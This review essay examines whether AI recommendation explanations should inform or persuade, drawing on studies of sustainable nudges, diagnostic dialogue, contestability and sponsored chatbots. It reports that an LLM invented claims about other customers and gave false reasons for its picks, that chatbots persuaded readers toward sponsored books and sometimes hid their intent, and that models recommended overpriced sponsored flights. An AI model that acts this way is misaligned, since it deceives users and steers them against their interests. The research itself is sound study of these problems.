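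Explanations also affect which beliefs people give up. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three studies in which people who faced information that conflicted with their beliefs consistently preferred to revise them in the way an explanation suggested. Classical theories of belief change do not always capture this preference. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, treat explaining as an act of communication that also gives the listener information about the explainer, who may be a machine. A clear explanation of plan A might therefore make the saver think better of both the plan and the assistant.

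Researchers who compare persuasive and neutral wording run into the same difficulty. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), it is hard to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are. Adding a vivid example, for instance, also adds information and length. Defenders of combining explanation and persuasion argue that if a designer cannot write an explanation without influencing people, she should decide what influence she wants and take responsibility for it.

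But the influence is not always large enough to change decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts used an AI system that recommended changes to nurses' shifts. They welcomed its explanations, and four of them said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were, although a small effect is still possible. Eye-tracking showed that the experts spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan itself. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the experts' own checking, an influence that can't be measured by counting accepted recommendations.

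### Steering people to greener coffee and hotels

People other than sellers also have an interest in persuasive explanations. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, used a language model to write explanations intended to steer people towards more sustainable products. In two randomised studies, 262 participants chose an instant coffee and 267 chose a hotel in Vienna.

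Participants said what they wanted in a coffee or a hotel, such as a dark roast or a pool, and ranked those features. A program then recommended four items that matched their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four were greener. The greener coffees had packaging with an environmental claim, such as being recyclable, and the greener hotels had a certificate such as Green Key. Every item came with a two-sentence explanation, and each participant saw one of four versions.

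The first version never mentioned sustainability. The second mentioned it plainly, for example by saying that the hotel "is also recommended for its Green Key certification". The third described a benefit, saying that the certificate means the hotel actively reduces environmental harm. The fourth appealed to a social norm, saying that many guests booking in the area had chosen the hotel for its certificate.

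| Explanation of the greener items | Share choosing a greener item | Odds ratio against no mention |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of sustainability | 51% | – |
| Plain statement | 54% | 1.08 |
| Benefit | 69% | 2.39 |
| Social norm | 67% | 1.89 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. These ratios account for differences in participants' environmental values, age and other characteristics. The plain statement had no statistically reliable effect on choices, but the other two did. The results were similar for coffee and hotels. Participants who read the plain statement still gave the explanations better ratings than those who read nothing about sustainability, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have thought that the plain statement worked.

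The choices were hypothetical, so the effect on real bookings might be smaller. The greener items also carried the same badge in all three versions that mentioned sustainability. The badge therefore cannot explain why the benefit and the social norm did better than the plain statement, but a pilot study suggested that the text would have had a much weaker effect without the badge.

Halimeh and colleagues told participants that the study was about decision making in recommendation tasks. They deliberately left out sustainability so that participants would not be thinking about it before they chose. Researchers often withhold what they are testing for this reason, and here the participants had agreed to take part and an ethics committee had approved the study. An online shop that withheld the same aim could not justify doing so on these grounds.

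### Does a good aim justify the wording?

Even if greener hotels are better for the world, the explanations were partly false accounts of why the system recommended them. The prompt told the language model to say that the item was recommended because of its sustainability. But the program that scored the items counted only how well they matched the participant's wishes. The experimenters had reserved two of the four places for greener items and two for the others, so a hotel's sustainability certificate gave it no advantage.

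The social norm also relied on claims about other customers that, as far as the published prompt shows, the model invented. The model had to describe what similar customers had "actually" done, but its prompt contained only the participant's preferences and the item's attributes, with no record of what anyone had bought. The researchers found that 99.2 per cent of the explanations passed a check of their claims about packaging and certificates, but the check did not cover the claims about other customers. Even if those claims were true, they would resemble Hunter's "everyone else is", which persuades without explaining anything.

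The benefit version is easier to defend. It told people what a certificate is for, which many travellers may not know, and it had the largest effect. Some of its wording was exaggerated, such as the claim that a certificate helps to preserve the planet for generations to come. But the study does not show that false reasons were necessary to promote certified hotels. A booking site could keep the useful information and make the rest true by giving certified hotels extra points in its ranking. It could then write, "We favour hotels with a Green Key certificate because they have to meet environmental standards." That sentence would both describe the system accurately and give people a reason to choose the hotel.

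The study also made the moral question easier than it would be in practice. Participants saw no prices, and the greener items matched their main wishes as well as the others did, so they could see no downside to choosing green. If the certified hotel cost €40 more a night, the site would be promoting the public good partly at the traveller's expense, and she would have a stronger claim to know that.

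### Unavoidable influence and deliberate influence

The psychological findings show that explanations influence people, but not that designers may aim at a particular influence. Suppose the assistant's owner tests two drafts of an explanation for plan A and finds that fewer savers accept the plan after reading the draft that says early withdrawal forfeits the interest. An owner who wants savers to choose well keeps the warning, while an owner who wants acceptances deletes it. The second owner cannot justify the deletion by saying that influence is unavoidable, because both drafts influence savers.

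Liu and colleagues want designers to consider when AI is unsuitable for a task, and their cautionary alerts may reduce acceptance. They could fairly reply to anyone who equates rhetoric with selling that they do not recommend always seeking acceptance. But their measures of successful appeals include perceived trust and user engagement, which can rise whether or not the system deserves them. A designer who followed the framework would need another measure, such as discernment, to tell good persuasion from the kind Liu and colleagues reject.

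The problem is worse when the provider gains from a choice that is bad for the user. Liu and colleagues themselves describe a finance app that rewards people with a green thumbs-up for following its savings advice, and a clinical system that mentions a drug's better recovery rates but not the nausea it causes. In the savings example, plan A's provider pays the commission whether or not the plan suits the saver.

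Defenders can answer that honesty is often in the provider's interest. Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence that nudging people through recommendations can work in the short run but lower their opinion of the system and make them less inclined to keep using it. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) cites research in which admitting a product's weaknesses affected both the seller's credibility and the message's persuasiveness, depending on how the seller constructed the message. These incentives help most when customers return often and can tell whether the advice was good. The saver may choose a three-year plan only once, and she may never learn how plan B would have turned out.

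### Openness about the aim

The second position calls for combining explanation and persuasion openly, and its moral case may depend more on the openness than on how good the cause is. People treat a salesperson's reasons differently from a friend's because they know what the salesperson wants. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* calls this reasoning about a seller's goals and tactics "persuasion knowledge". People can use it only if they recognise that someone is selling, which the ambiguous "because" in a recommendation can conceal.

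Persuasive explanations may still work when people know their aim. Halimeh and colleagues say that anyone who deploys such explanations should disclose their persuasive intent, and they cite earlier experiments in which nudges often still worked after people had learned about them. They did not test whether disclosure would change the effect on hotel choices in their own study. If the effect disappeared, that would suggest it had depended on people not knowing the aim.

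The defenders' best reply is that plain information can also fail to help people. Participants found the plain information about sustainability useful, but it barely affected what they chose. Both persuasive versions made the choice feel easier without making people less satisfied with it. Perhaps they helped people act on values they already held. This is unclear because the study does not report whether the extra green choices came from people who cared about the environment. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for environmental values, but that does not show who changed their choice.

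Defenders also disagree about which methods openness can make acceptable. Hunter calls emotional arguments, framing and appeals to authority "mildly manipulative", but Liu and colleagues treat similar techniques as ordinary tools of explanation design. If the saver knows that the assistant wants her to choose plan A, she can more easily discount its cheerful tone, but she doesn't learn from this whether she can leave the money untouched for three years or what she will lose if she can't.

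## The case for treating a recommendation as an argument the user can contest

The third position is that the saver should be able to challenge the recommendation of plan A and get answers she can test. Supporters of this view judge an AI system's explanation by the standards of a good argument, because they think people who ask for an explanation often want the system to justify its output.

Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, develop this view for doctors who consult a diagnostic AI. They work in argumentation theory, which studies how people argue and how they should. Because different kinds of conversation have different aims and rules, the researchers ask which kind the doctor and the AI are having.

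### Explanatory dialogue and critical discussion

The obvious model for a system justifying its recommendation to a user is the explanatory dialogue, which the philosopher Douglas Walton described in works published between 2004 and 2011. It starts when one person is puzzled by something that doesn't fit her expectations, such as a patient's dark urine, and the other person understands it. They agree on their roles and on what they both already understand. The puzzled person asks for an explanation, then accepts the answer or asks for more. The dialogue succeeds if she gains the explainer's understanding, and it ends when she has no questions left.

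Walton's model starts from the assumption that the explainer understands the matter. A doctor can assume this of a senior colleague, but she needs to find out whether the AI has assessed the patient correctly. Walton does allow an explanatory dialogue to become an argumentative one when the user starts to challenge the answers.

In Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's model of critical discussion, one party makes a claim and the other doubts it. The party who made the claim must defend it against the other's objections and give it up if the defence fails. If the defence succeeds, the doubter must drop the objections. The aim is to settle whether the claim deserves acceptance, which requires more than helping a party understand it better.

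### Anaemia or leukaemia?

Bodlović and colleagues take a case from a collection of medical exam questions with explanations by volunteer doctors. A 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy comes to the emergency department after a few days of dark urine, with a high fever and a dry cough. They write a conversation a doctor might have with an AI about her.

| Step | Speaker | What the speaker asks or answers |
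|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | Why does the patient have these symptoms? |
| 2 | AI | She has autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, associated with a respiratory infection. |
| 3 | Doctor | Why anaemia? Acute leukaemia would also explain the dark urine, fever and cough. |
| 4 | AI | Anaemia is the best explanation of the symptoms. |
| 5 | Doctor | Why is it a better explanation than leukaemia? |
| 6 | AI | Anaemia explains everything. Leukaemia doesn't explain why her blood contains no blasts, or why it contains panagglutinin. |

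In this kind of anaemia, the body's own antibodies destroy its red blood cells. A panagglutinin is an antibody that reacts with nearly all red cells. Blasts are immature blood cells that doctors expect to find in acute leukaemia.

At step 1 the doctor knows that the symptoms are real and wants to know their cause. By step 3 she has a diagnosis but doubts it, so she asks the other kind of "why" question, seeking reasons to believe it. The symptoms that the anaemia explained at step 2 serve as evidence for it at step 6. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do.

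An ordinary diagnostic program could carry out step 2. Bodlović and colleagues say that explainable AI comes in only at step 4, after the doctor has challenged the diagnosis. Everything the AI contributes after that is argument.

They also consider whether the doctor only needs the AI to clarify its terms. Translating statistical jargon helps, but a perfectly clear answer may still be a bad one. If a system inferred the anaemia from a traffic accident the patient had twenty years ago, the doctor would understand every word but have no reason to believe the diagnosis.

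### Does the doctor want to understand?

One could reply that the doctor is still seeking understanding at steps 3 to 6, only of a more demanding sort. Bodlović and colleagues answer this with the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, in which a person understands why something is so only if they can draw the right conclusions about similar cases.

If the woman was never addicted to drugs, her doctor doesn't need to know whether the diagnosis would change if she had been. Such hypothetical questions are useful to the engineers who train the software, because it has to work for many people, but doctors seldom need to ask them during a consultation. The doctor typically wants a well-supported diagnosis of this patient, which doesn't require learning anything that applies to the next one.

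Bodlović and colleagues also give a case in which the two aims overlap. Suppose someone asks whether the diagnosis would be the same if the patient were 62, or had no fever. A doctor who gets this wrong probably misjudges how much age and fever count as evidence, and so may misjudge the real patient too. To rule out leukaemia, the doctor also has to imagine that the woman has it, work out which findings would follow, and compare them with the actual ones. So justifying a diagnosis sometimes requires understanding, but the doctor wants that understanding in order to pick the right diagnosis.

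Their other argument is that understanding is too easy to achieve. Suppose an AI overlooks a misleading symptom that would have led it to the wrong diagnosis. On Hills's account, it can still understand why the correct diagnosis is true, but a doctor should not be content with this, because the AI reached the diagnosis by ignoring relevant evidence.

But luck can also be a reason not to insist on justification. Suppose the AI is right about this woman, on good medical grounds, but would be wrong about any other set of symptoms. By common philosophical standards its diagnosis is not justified, because a method that unreliable is right only by accident. The doctor might not care, because this patient gets the right treatment. Bodlović and colleagues conclude that the final aim is a true diagnosis, and that justification and understanding matter as means to it. In practice, though, a doctor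 can't know that she has met the one case the system gets right unless she checks the argument about blasts and panagglutinin herself, so she has a reason to demand it.

They rank critical discussion above explanatory dialogue, and inquiry, in which people gather evidence together to establish whether something is true, above both. The ranking suits a doctor and a diagnostic program that both serve the patient. It suits the savings assistant less well because the assistant's owner earns a commission on plan A, so the saver is better off treating the recommendation as a claim from an interested party.

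### Answers, rivals and a way to lose

If a recommendation is an argument, the system needs to answer the challenge the user made. At step 4 the AI repeats that anaemia is the best explanation, so the doctor has to ask again. A doctor who has reached a different diagnosis also needs to know whether the AI took her evidence into account. If it did, its disagreement is a reason to reconsider, but if it didn't, her evidence may be a reason to reject its answer. So she sometimes needs to know something about how the system reached its recommendation in order to weigh the case for it.

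*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists questions that a patient might reasonably raise about a diagnosis made with AI advice, including which alternatives the doctor considered, whether the system is racially biased, and whether its developers have a conflict of interest. If a saver asked the savings assistant about conflicts of interest, a truthful answer would reveal the commission. But a saver who has no reason to suspect a commission won't ask about it, so a rule that the system must answer challenges won't help her, and the assistant has to disclose such facts without being asked.

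The same goes for rival options. The doctor in the example knew enough to suggest leukaemia, but most patients could not name the disease that theirs might be confused with. Ploug and Holm add that most diagnostic AI systems work from the data up to a label without comparing possible labels. Such systems may therefore have no ready answer to why the patient has X and not Y, a question that human diagnosis routinely addresses. A language model can always write an answer, even if it never made the comparison. Both kinds of system should present the strongest alternative without being asked when they recommend X to a layperson, as interfaces that show evidence for and against an option do.

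Finally, the system must be able to lose the argument. If a new blood test found blasts, the AI should withdraw or at least weaken its diagnosis. The savings assistant should switch to plan B if the saver says she will probably need her money early. An assistant that only produces more reasons for plan A, however politely, isn't taking part in a critical discussion.

Current models can fail in two opposite ways when a user contests their answers. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test of seven models in which users repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between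 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of responses affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between affirming and rejecting it. A concession is of no use to a user if she could have got it by repeating herself. She needs a system that changes its recommendation when she gives it a good reason and otherwise keeps it.

### Contestability

Lawyers and computer scientists have worked on the related problem of how people can challenge decisions machines make about them. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

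Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They contrast it with recourse, which tells the person how to get a better decision next time. Telling a rejected applicant "With one more internship you would have reached the interview" is recourse. It helps her plan but gives her no grounds for saying that the rejection was wrong.

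Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what such grounds would be. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for someone with features x, and let τ be the probability above which the bank has chosen to lend. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y. It is *epistemically correct* if it approves the loan exactly when p(x) > τ. The bank knows neither y nor p, so its software approves the loan when

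p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file. Each gap between what the bank wants to know and what it uses gives the applicant something to contest:

- The information on file may be wrong. Suppose τ is 80 per cent and the file puts her income at €24,000 when she earns €42,000. If the correction lifts the model's estimate from 72 to 86 per cent (invented figures), the bank should reverse its decision.
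- The model may be an arbitrary choice. If other models with equally good support would have approved her, the bank has no good reason to rely on the one that didn't. Freiesleben and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity.
- The features may be accurate but leave out something decisive. A student whom a program accuses of cheating might have dated drafts that show she wrote the essay herself.

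These grounds appeal to the decision maker's own principles, which is useful because most disputes never reach a court. The bank already says it wants to lend to people who will repay, so the applicant doesn't have to persuade it to adopt a different goal. A critical discussion works similarly, since each party can hold the other to what it has already accepted.

Popular explanation methods are much less help to a loan applicant who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the bank tells her it would have approved the loan if she had earned €10 more. She may reasonably think that €10 should not change the answer. If so, the mistake could be either her rejection or the approval of an applicant earning €10 more. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations, combined with common sense, reveal at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case. Huang and Grote are also pessimistic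 about single explanations, and suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. An applicant could then test whether a different postcode alone would have got her the loan.

Someone contesting a recommendation needs more than information. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Reviewers need access to the record, and the provider should not choose which cases they hear. Ploug and Holm think that when a patient suspects a diagnosis is wrong, contesting it may in some cases involve a right to a second opinion.

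Unlike the rejected applicant, the saver has no decision to overturn, because she can ignore the assistant. If she can't contest its advice, she loses the chance to improve it before she acts. The burden of proof also differs. Huang and Grote say that a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, while developers have to show that the model is reliable overall. In a critical discussion, whoever makes a claim has to defend it once someone doubts it. Treating recommendations as arguments therefore requires more of the system than these accounts of contestability do, and less of the user, though she still has to raise the doubt.

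### Do people argue with a machine?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung which suggest that people often won't contest a recommendation. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

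People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded.

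Three variations support this explanation. Participants argued with the AI more, and its advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that it could be persuaded, and also when the researchers gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants got a one-way message. This last result compares an AI with a human, and a one-way message stops people from arguing with either, so it doesn't show that one-way advice is safer.

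Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025), in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*, found the same belief about machines in a setting closer to contesting a recommendation. In three experiments, consumers who got an unfavourable outcome from an AI were more likely to turn to a human to change it than consumers who got one from a person, because they expected a human to be more open to persuasion. The effect was weaker when the firm told them that humans and AI reached similar outcomes. So some people who don't argue with the machine may still contest its decision if they can reach a person.

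Tomaino reports the direction of the effects but not their size, and other experiments have not found the same pattern. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, a language model argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers called it an AI or a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found no reliable difference in how much people counterargued. Its participants also saw the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as a greater threat to their freedom. The topics may explain the conflicting results, since facts count for more against a conspiracy theory than in a dispute about morning exercise. People may also argue less with a human expert than with a fellow participant. Recommendations mix facts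 with preferences, so it is hard to say which results apply to them.

Even a user who does argue may be outmatched. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. An ordinary saver who gets a dozen claims in a few seconds can hardly test each one, so a system meant to be open to challenge should probably keep its answers short.

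These findings weaken the third position most where it relies on users to object. A recommendation can meet the standards of argument even if nobody challenges it, just as a proof can be sound before anyone checks it. But a provider can't conclude that its advice is good because few users object, or rely on users to catch its mistakes. Some challenges have to come from people whose job is to make them, such as auditors and independent reviewers.

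Telling users that the system can change its recommendation, if it can, might get more of them to argue, but it is less clear whether they would then choose better. On Tomaino's account, arguing makes people harder to persuade because they come up with reasons for what they already thought. They would then resist good advice as well as bad. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing political views when these came from an AI. Lu hopes that this lower resistance could help to reduce polarisation. The doctor who asked about leukaemia, however, named a rival diagnosis and asked for the evidence against it. She was not defending an opinion of her own, and she would have learned something from either answer.

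## What persuasive explanations do to people's choices of products and media

The case for combining explanation and persuasion is much stronger if the explanations that persuade people to accept a recommendation also lead them to things they turn out to like. Researchers first tested this on recommender systems, which predict which films, books or products a person will like, usually from past ratings or purchases. The stakes are low, but films suit this research because people can watch one and say soon afterwards whether they liked it.

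### Seven aims of explanation

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can serve.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
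| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

A transparent explanation describes how the system chose an item, while an effective one gives information about the item that helps people choose well. Amazon's line "Customers who bought this item also bought" is transparent because it shows shoppers where the suggestion came from. The explanation "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose well even if the program had no data on the film's humour and recommended it because people with similar tastes had rated it highly.

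Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*. They write that effectiveness is an aim of explanation that benefits users, while persuasiveness benefits providers such as sellers. They add that a persuasive explanation need not honestly reflect how the model works and may have to stress whatever sells. Their definition of effectiveness includes satisfaction and trust. Tintarev and Masthoff's narrower definition is more useful here because a satisfied user can still choose badly.

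### Measuring overselling

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared the persuasiveness of 21 kinds of explanation for a film recommender by asking people how likely they were to see the film. The most persuasive was a bar chart of the ratings that people with similar tastes had given the film. Naming a favourite actor also worked well, though reactions varied a lot. Showing the system's confidence made no significant difference. Tintarev and Masthoff point out in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008) that the ratings in the data leaned positive, so a chart of them would make most films look good. Because the study measured how likely people were to see a film, it couldn't show whether they would have enjoyed it.

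In *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked people to rate a book from the explanation alone, then again after reading online reviews of it as a substitute for reading the book. They subtracted the second rating from the first, so a positive result means that the explanation made the book look better than it later seemed.

Suppose a reader would rate four books 2, 3, 5 and 6 out of 7 after reading them. The table shows the ratings she expects to give after reading each of three kinds of explanation (all the figures are invented).

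| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Average gap | Average gap, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after reading the book | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| Expected from a sales pitch | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| Expected from a vague remark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Expected from a good description | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score of +2 means that the pitch oversells books by two points on average, which leads people to buy things they won't like. A text that made every book look two points worse than it was would score −2 and lead people to miss things they would have liked.

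An explanation with an average gap of zero can still be unhelpful. The vague remark scores zero because its errors cancel out, but it doesn't help the reader choose a book. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the first and second ratings were correlated, and Tintarev and Masthoff averaged the absolute values of the gaps.

In Herlocker's comparison, a bar chart did best at getting people interested. Bilgic and Mooney tested a similar chart for book recommendations and, by their measure, it led people to overestimate how much they would later like the books.

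### Satisfied users and bad predictions

In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiment with 47 people, those who saw a bar chart of customer reviews rated digital cameras 0.77 points lower than they did after reading the reviews themselves. The researchers had expected the chart to oversell the cameras too. Some participants distrusted charts based on only a few customers, and one objected that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good", so praise can apparently look too uniform to be convincing.

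The same experiment compared two kinds of short description. One gave the camera's type, brand and price, and the other gave the three features the participant had said she cared about most. The personalised descriptions were worse at predicting what people would think after reading the reviews, with an average error of 1.88 points against 1.14, yet people rated them as better explanations, at 3.27 out of 7 against 2.38. Part of the extra error may come from harder cases, because only 1.6 per cent of the ratings in the personalised group were "no opinion", against 16.7 per cent in the other. A designer who chose between the descriptions by asking users which they preferred would still have picked the less accurate ones.

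In another of their experiments, 48 people watched short films instead of reading reviews. Simply stating whether a film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films produced the smallest average error, 1.09 points, compared with about 1.7 for descriptions of the films' features. But people who saw only that statement answered "no opinion" 29 per cent of the time, and many of their other answers were at the middle of the scale. The statement probably did well for the same reason that the vague remark does better than the pitch in the table.

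Explanations still helped people form an opinion. People had no opinion of a film 36 per cent of the time when they saw only its title, and 16 per cent of the time after reading any of the explanations.

### A friend's like as a reason to listen

Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, tested explanations such as "7 of your friends like this". The 237 participants, mostly students, saw musicians they didn't know, with one of five social explanations taken from Facebook. They rated how likely they were to check out each musician on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.71 when the explanation named a close friend and added how many other friends liked the musician, compared with 2.08 when it named a friend picked at random.

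About five days later, 175 of the participants came back and listened to songs by some of the musicians, without seeing the explanations again. By then, the explanation they had read made no significant difference to how much they liked the music. Their earlier willingness to try a musician was also only weakly correlated with their liking for the music (0.17), accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in it.

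Sharma and Cosley conclude that such explanations are persuasive but not very informative, and may lead people astray. The first part is well supported, although the persuasion was weak. The warning goes further than the data, because no group in the study saw recommendations without explanations. People may be unable to predict much from a musician's name and photograph, with or without a friend's like. Participants also gave the two ratings in response to different questions, so the difference between them would not measure overselling.

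Some people may be much easier to persuade than others. Sharma and Cosley modelled the spread of ratings as a mixture of two curves:

h(x) = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·g(x)

Here f(x) describes the ratings people would give from their own expectations, g(x) describes the influence of the explanation, and 1 − a is the weight of that influence. The weight was 0.39 when the explanation showed a close friend and a count, and 0.26 when it showed only a count. For the 64 people who gave the highest ratings, it was 0.92. The 0.92 figure is hard to interpret because people keen on new music would give high ratings regardless of the explanation, and the model would count their enthusiasm as influence.

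### Selecting the good or the bad

In the savings example, the case for plan A contained only true sentences but left out the commission. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, a Google study by Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), tested how this kind of selection affects choices. Its 129 participants repeatedly chose one of three films they had not seen. A program had used each participant's ratings of other films to predict which of the three they would like most and least.

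Each film came with four short remarks taken from reviews, such as "action-packed" or "predictable". Normally two were favourable and two unfavourable. In the slanted versions, three or four of one film's remarks were of the same kind, while the other two films still had two of each.

Balog and colleagues highlight that favourable remarks made people almost 19 per cent more likely to choose the least suitable film, and that unfavourable ones made them 9 per cent less likely to choose the most suitable. These are relative changes. The share choosing the least suitable film rose from 32 to 38 per cent, and the share choosing the most suitable fell from 40 to 37 per cent. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

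Comparing the two slants gives a firmer result. When the remarks about the least suitable film were mostly favourable, 38 per cent of people chose it, compared with 21 per cent when the remarks were mostly unfavourable. The margins of error do not overlap. So a provider can change what people pick just by choosing which reviewers to quote.

The people who switched may not have chosen badly. They didn't watch the films, and "least suitable" was only the program's prediction. Without explanations, people chose the program's top-ranked film only 43 per cent of the time.

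### Explanations by language models

Language models made it easy to write a different explanation for every user. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) recommended films to 759 people in the United States. One group got no explanation, another got a generic one, and the third got one that compared the recommended film with films the person had already seen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both kinds of explanation.

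| Average rating, 1 to 7 | No explanation | Generic | Tied to viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.70 |
| Understanding and trust | 4.87 | 4.90 | 5.22 |
| Help in deciding | 5.24 | 5.27 | 5.27 |

The explanations tied to viewing history made people more willing to watch the film and more trusting of the recommendation. But people did not rate them as more useful for deciding, a score that included how well the text helped them judge whether they would like the film. The gain in willingness is also barely distinguishable from chance. After adjusting for each person rating several films, Feng and colleagues estimated it at 0.24 points over no explanation, with a standard error of 0.12.

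The generic explanations made people less willing to watch than no explanation did. They read like advertising copy, and one called *Interstellar* "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness". In interviews, some participants complained of "overly pushy" or "over the top" descriptions.

Feng and colleagues did not ask people what they thought of the films after watching them, and the coffee and hotel experiments on sustainable choices did not follow people after they chose. These newer studies measure persuasiveness more precisely than Bilgic and Mooney could, but they lack the second rating that Bilgic and Mooney collected.

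### Chatbots with something to sell

The effects are much larger when a chatbot can talk with the customer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a real Kindle book to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

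| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

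Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so they were no better or more suitable than the rest, and uninfluenced readers would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time. The persuading chatbot therefore shifted roughly 40 per cent of choices for a reason unrelated to the reader. The neutral chatbot also listed the sponsored books first, so most of the effect came from what the persuading chatbot wrote about them rather than their position on the screen.

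The labels test the idea that persuasion is acceptable if it is open. After a warning and with labels in view, 55.5 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without them. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a true reduction of up to about twelve points. This is worrying for anyone who hoped that openness would let people discount a sales pitch, but it also means that a seller with a good product risks little by disclosing its sponsorship.

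It is harder to tell whether the readers ended up with worse books. They could keep the book they had chosen or swap it for one dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. But people decided before reading anything, and they would also have wanted to keep a book that the chatbot had oversold. The test therefore cannot distinguish a book that suited its reader from one that was only described persuasively.

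The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot, and by about one point in the search group. As with the cameras, satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the system had helped people choose. Chatbot users were more satisfied than search users, but no more confident that their book suited them.

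Companies are already putting advertisements into AI answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper builds on an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It reports that when the user added a short request for a comparison table, sponsored recommendations became 47 times rarer on average across ten open-source models and disappeared in two OpenAI models.

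A table works well against recommendations of overpriced flights because price is the main thing to compare. It would help less with choosing a novel, whose appeal is hard to describe in a table. These tests also counted the models' recommendations rather than people's choices, and a person might have noticed the price without help.

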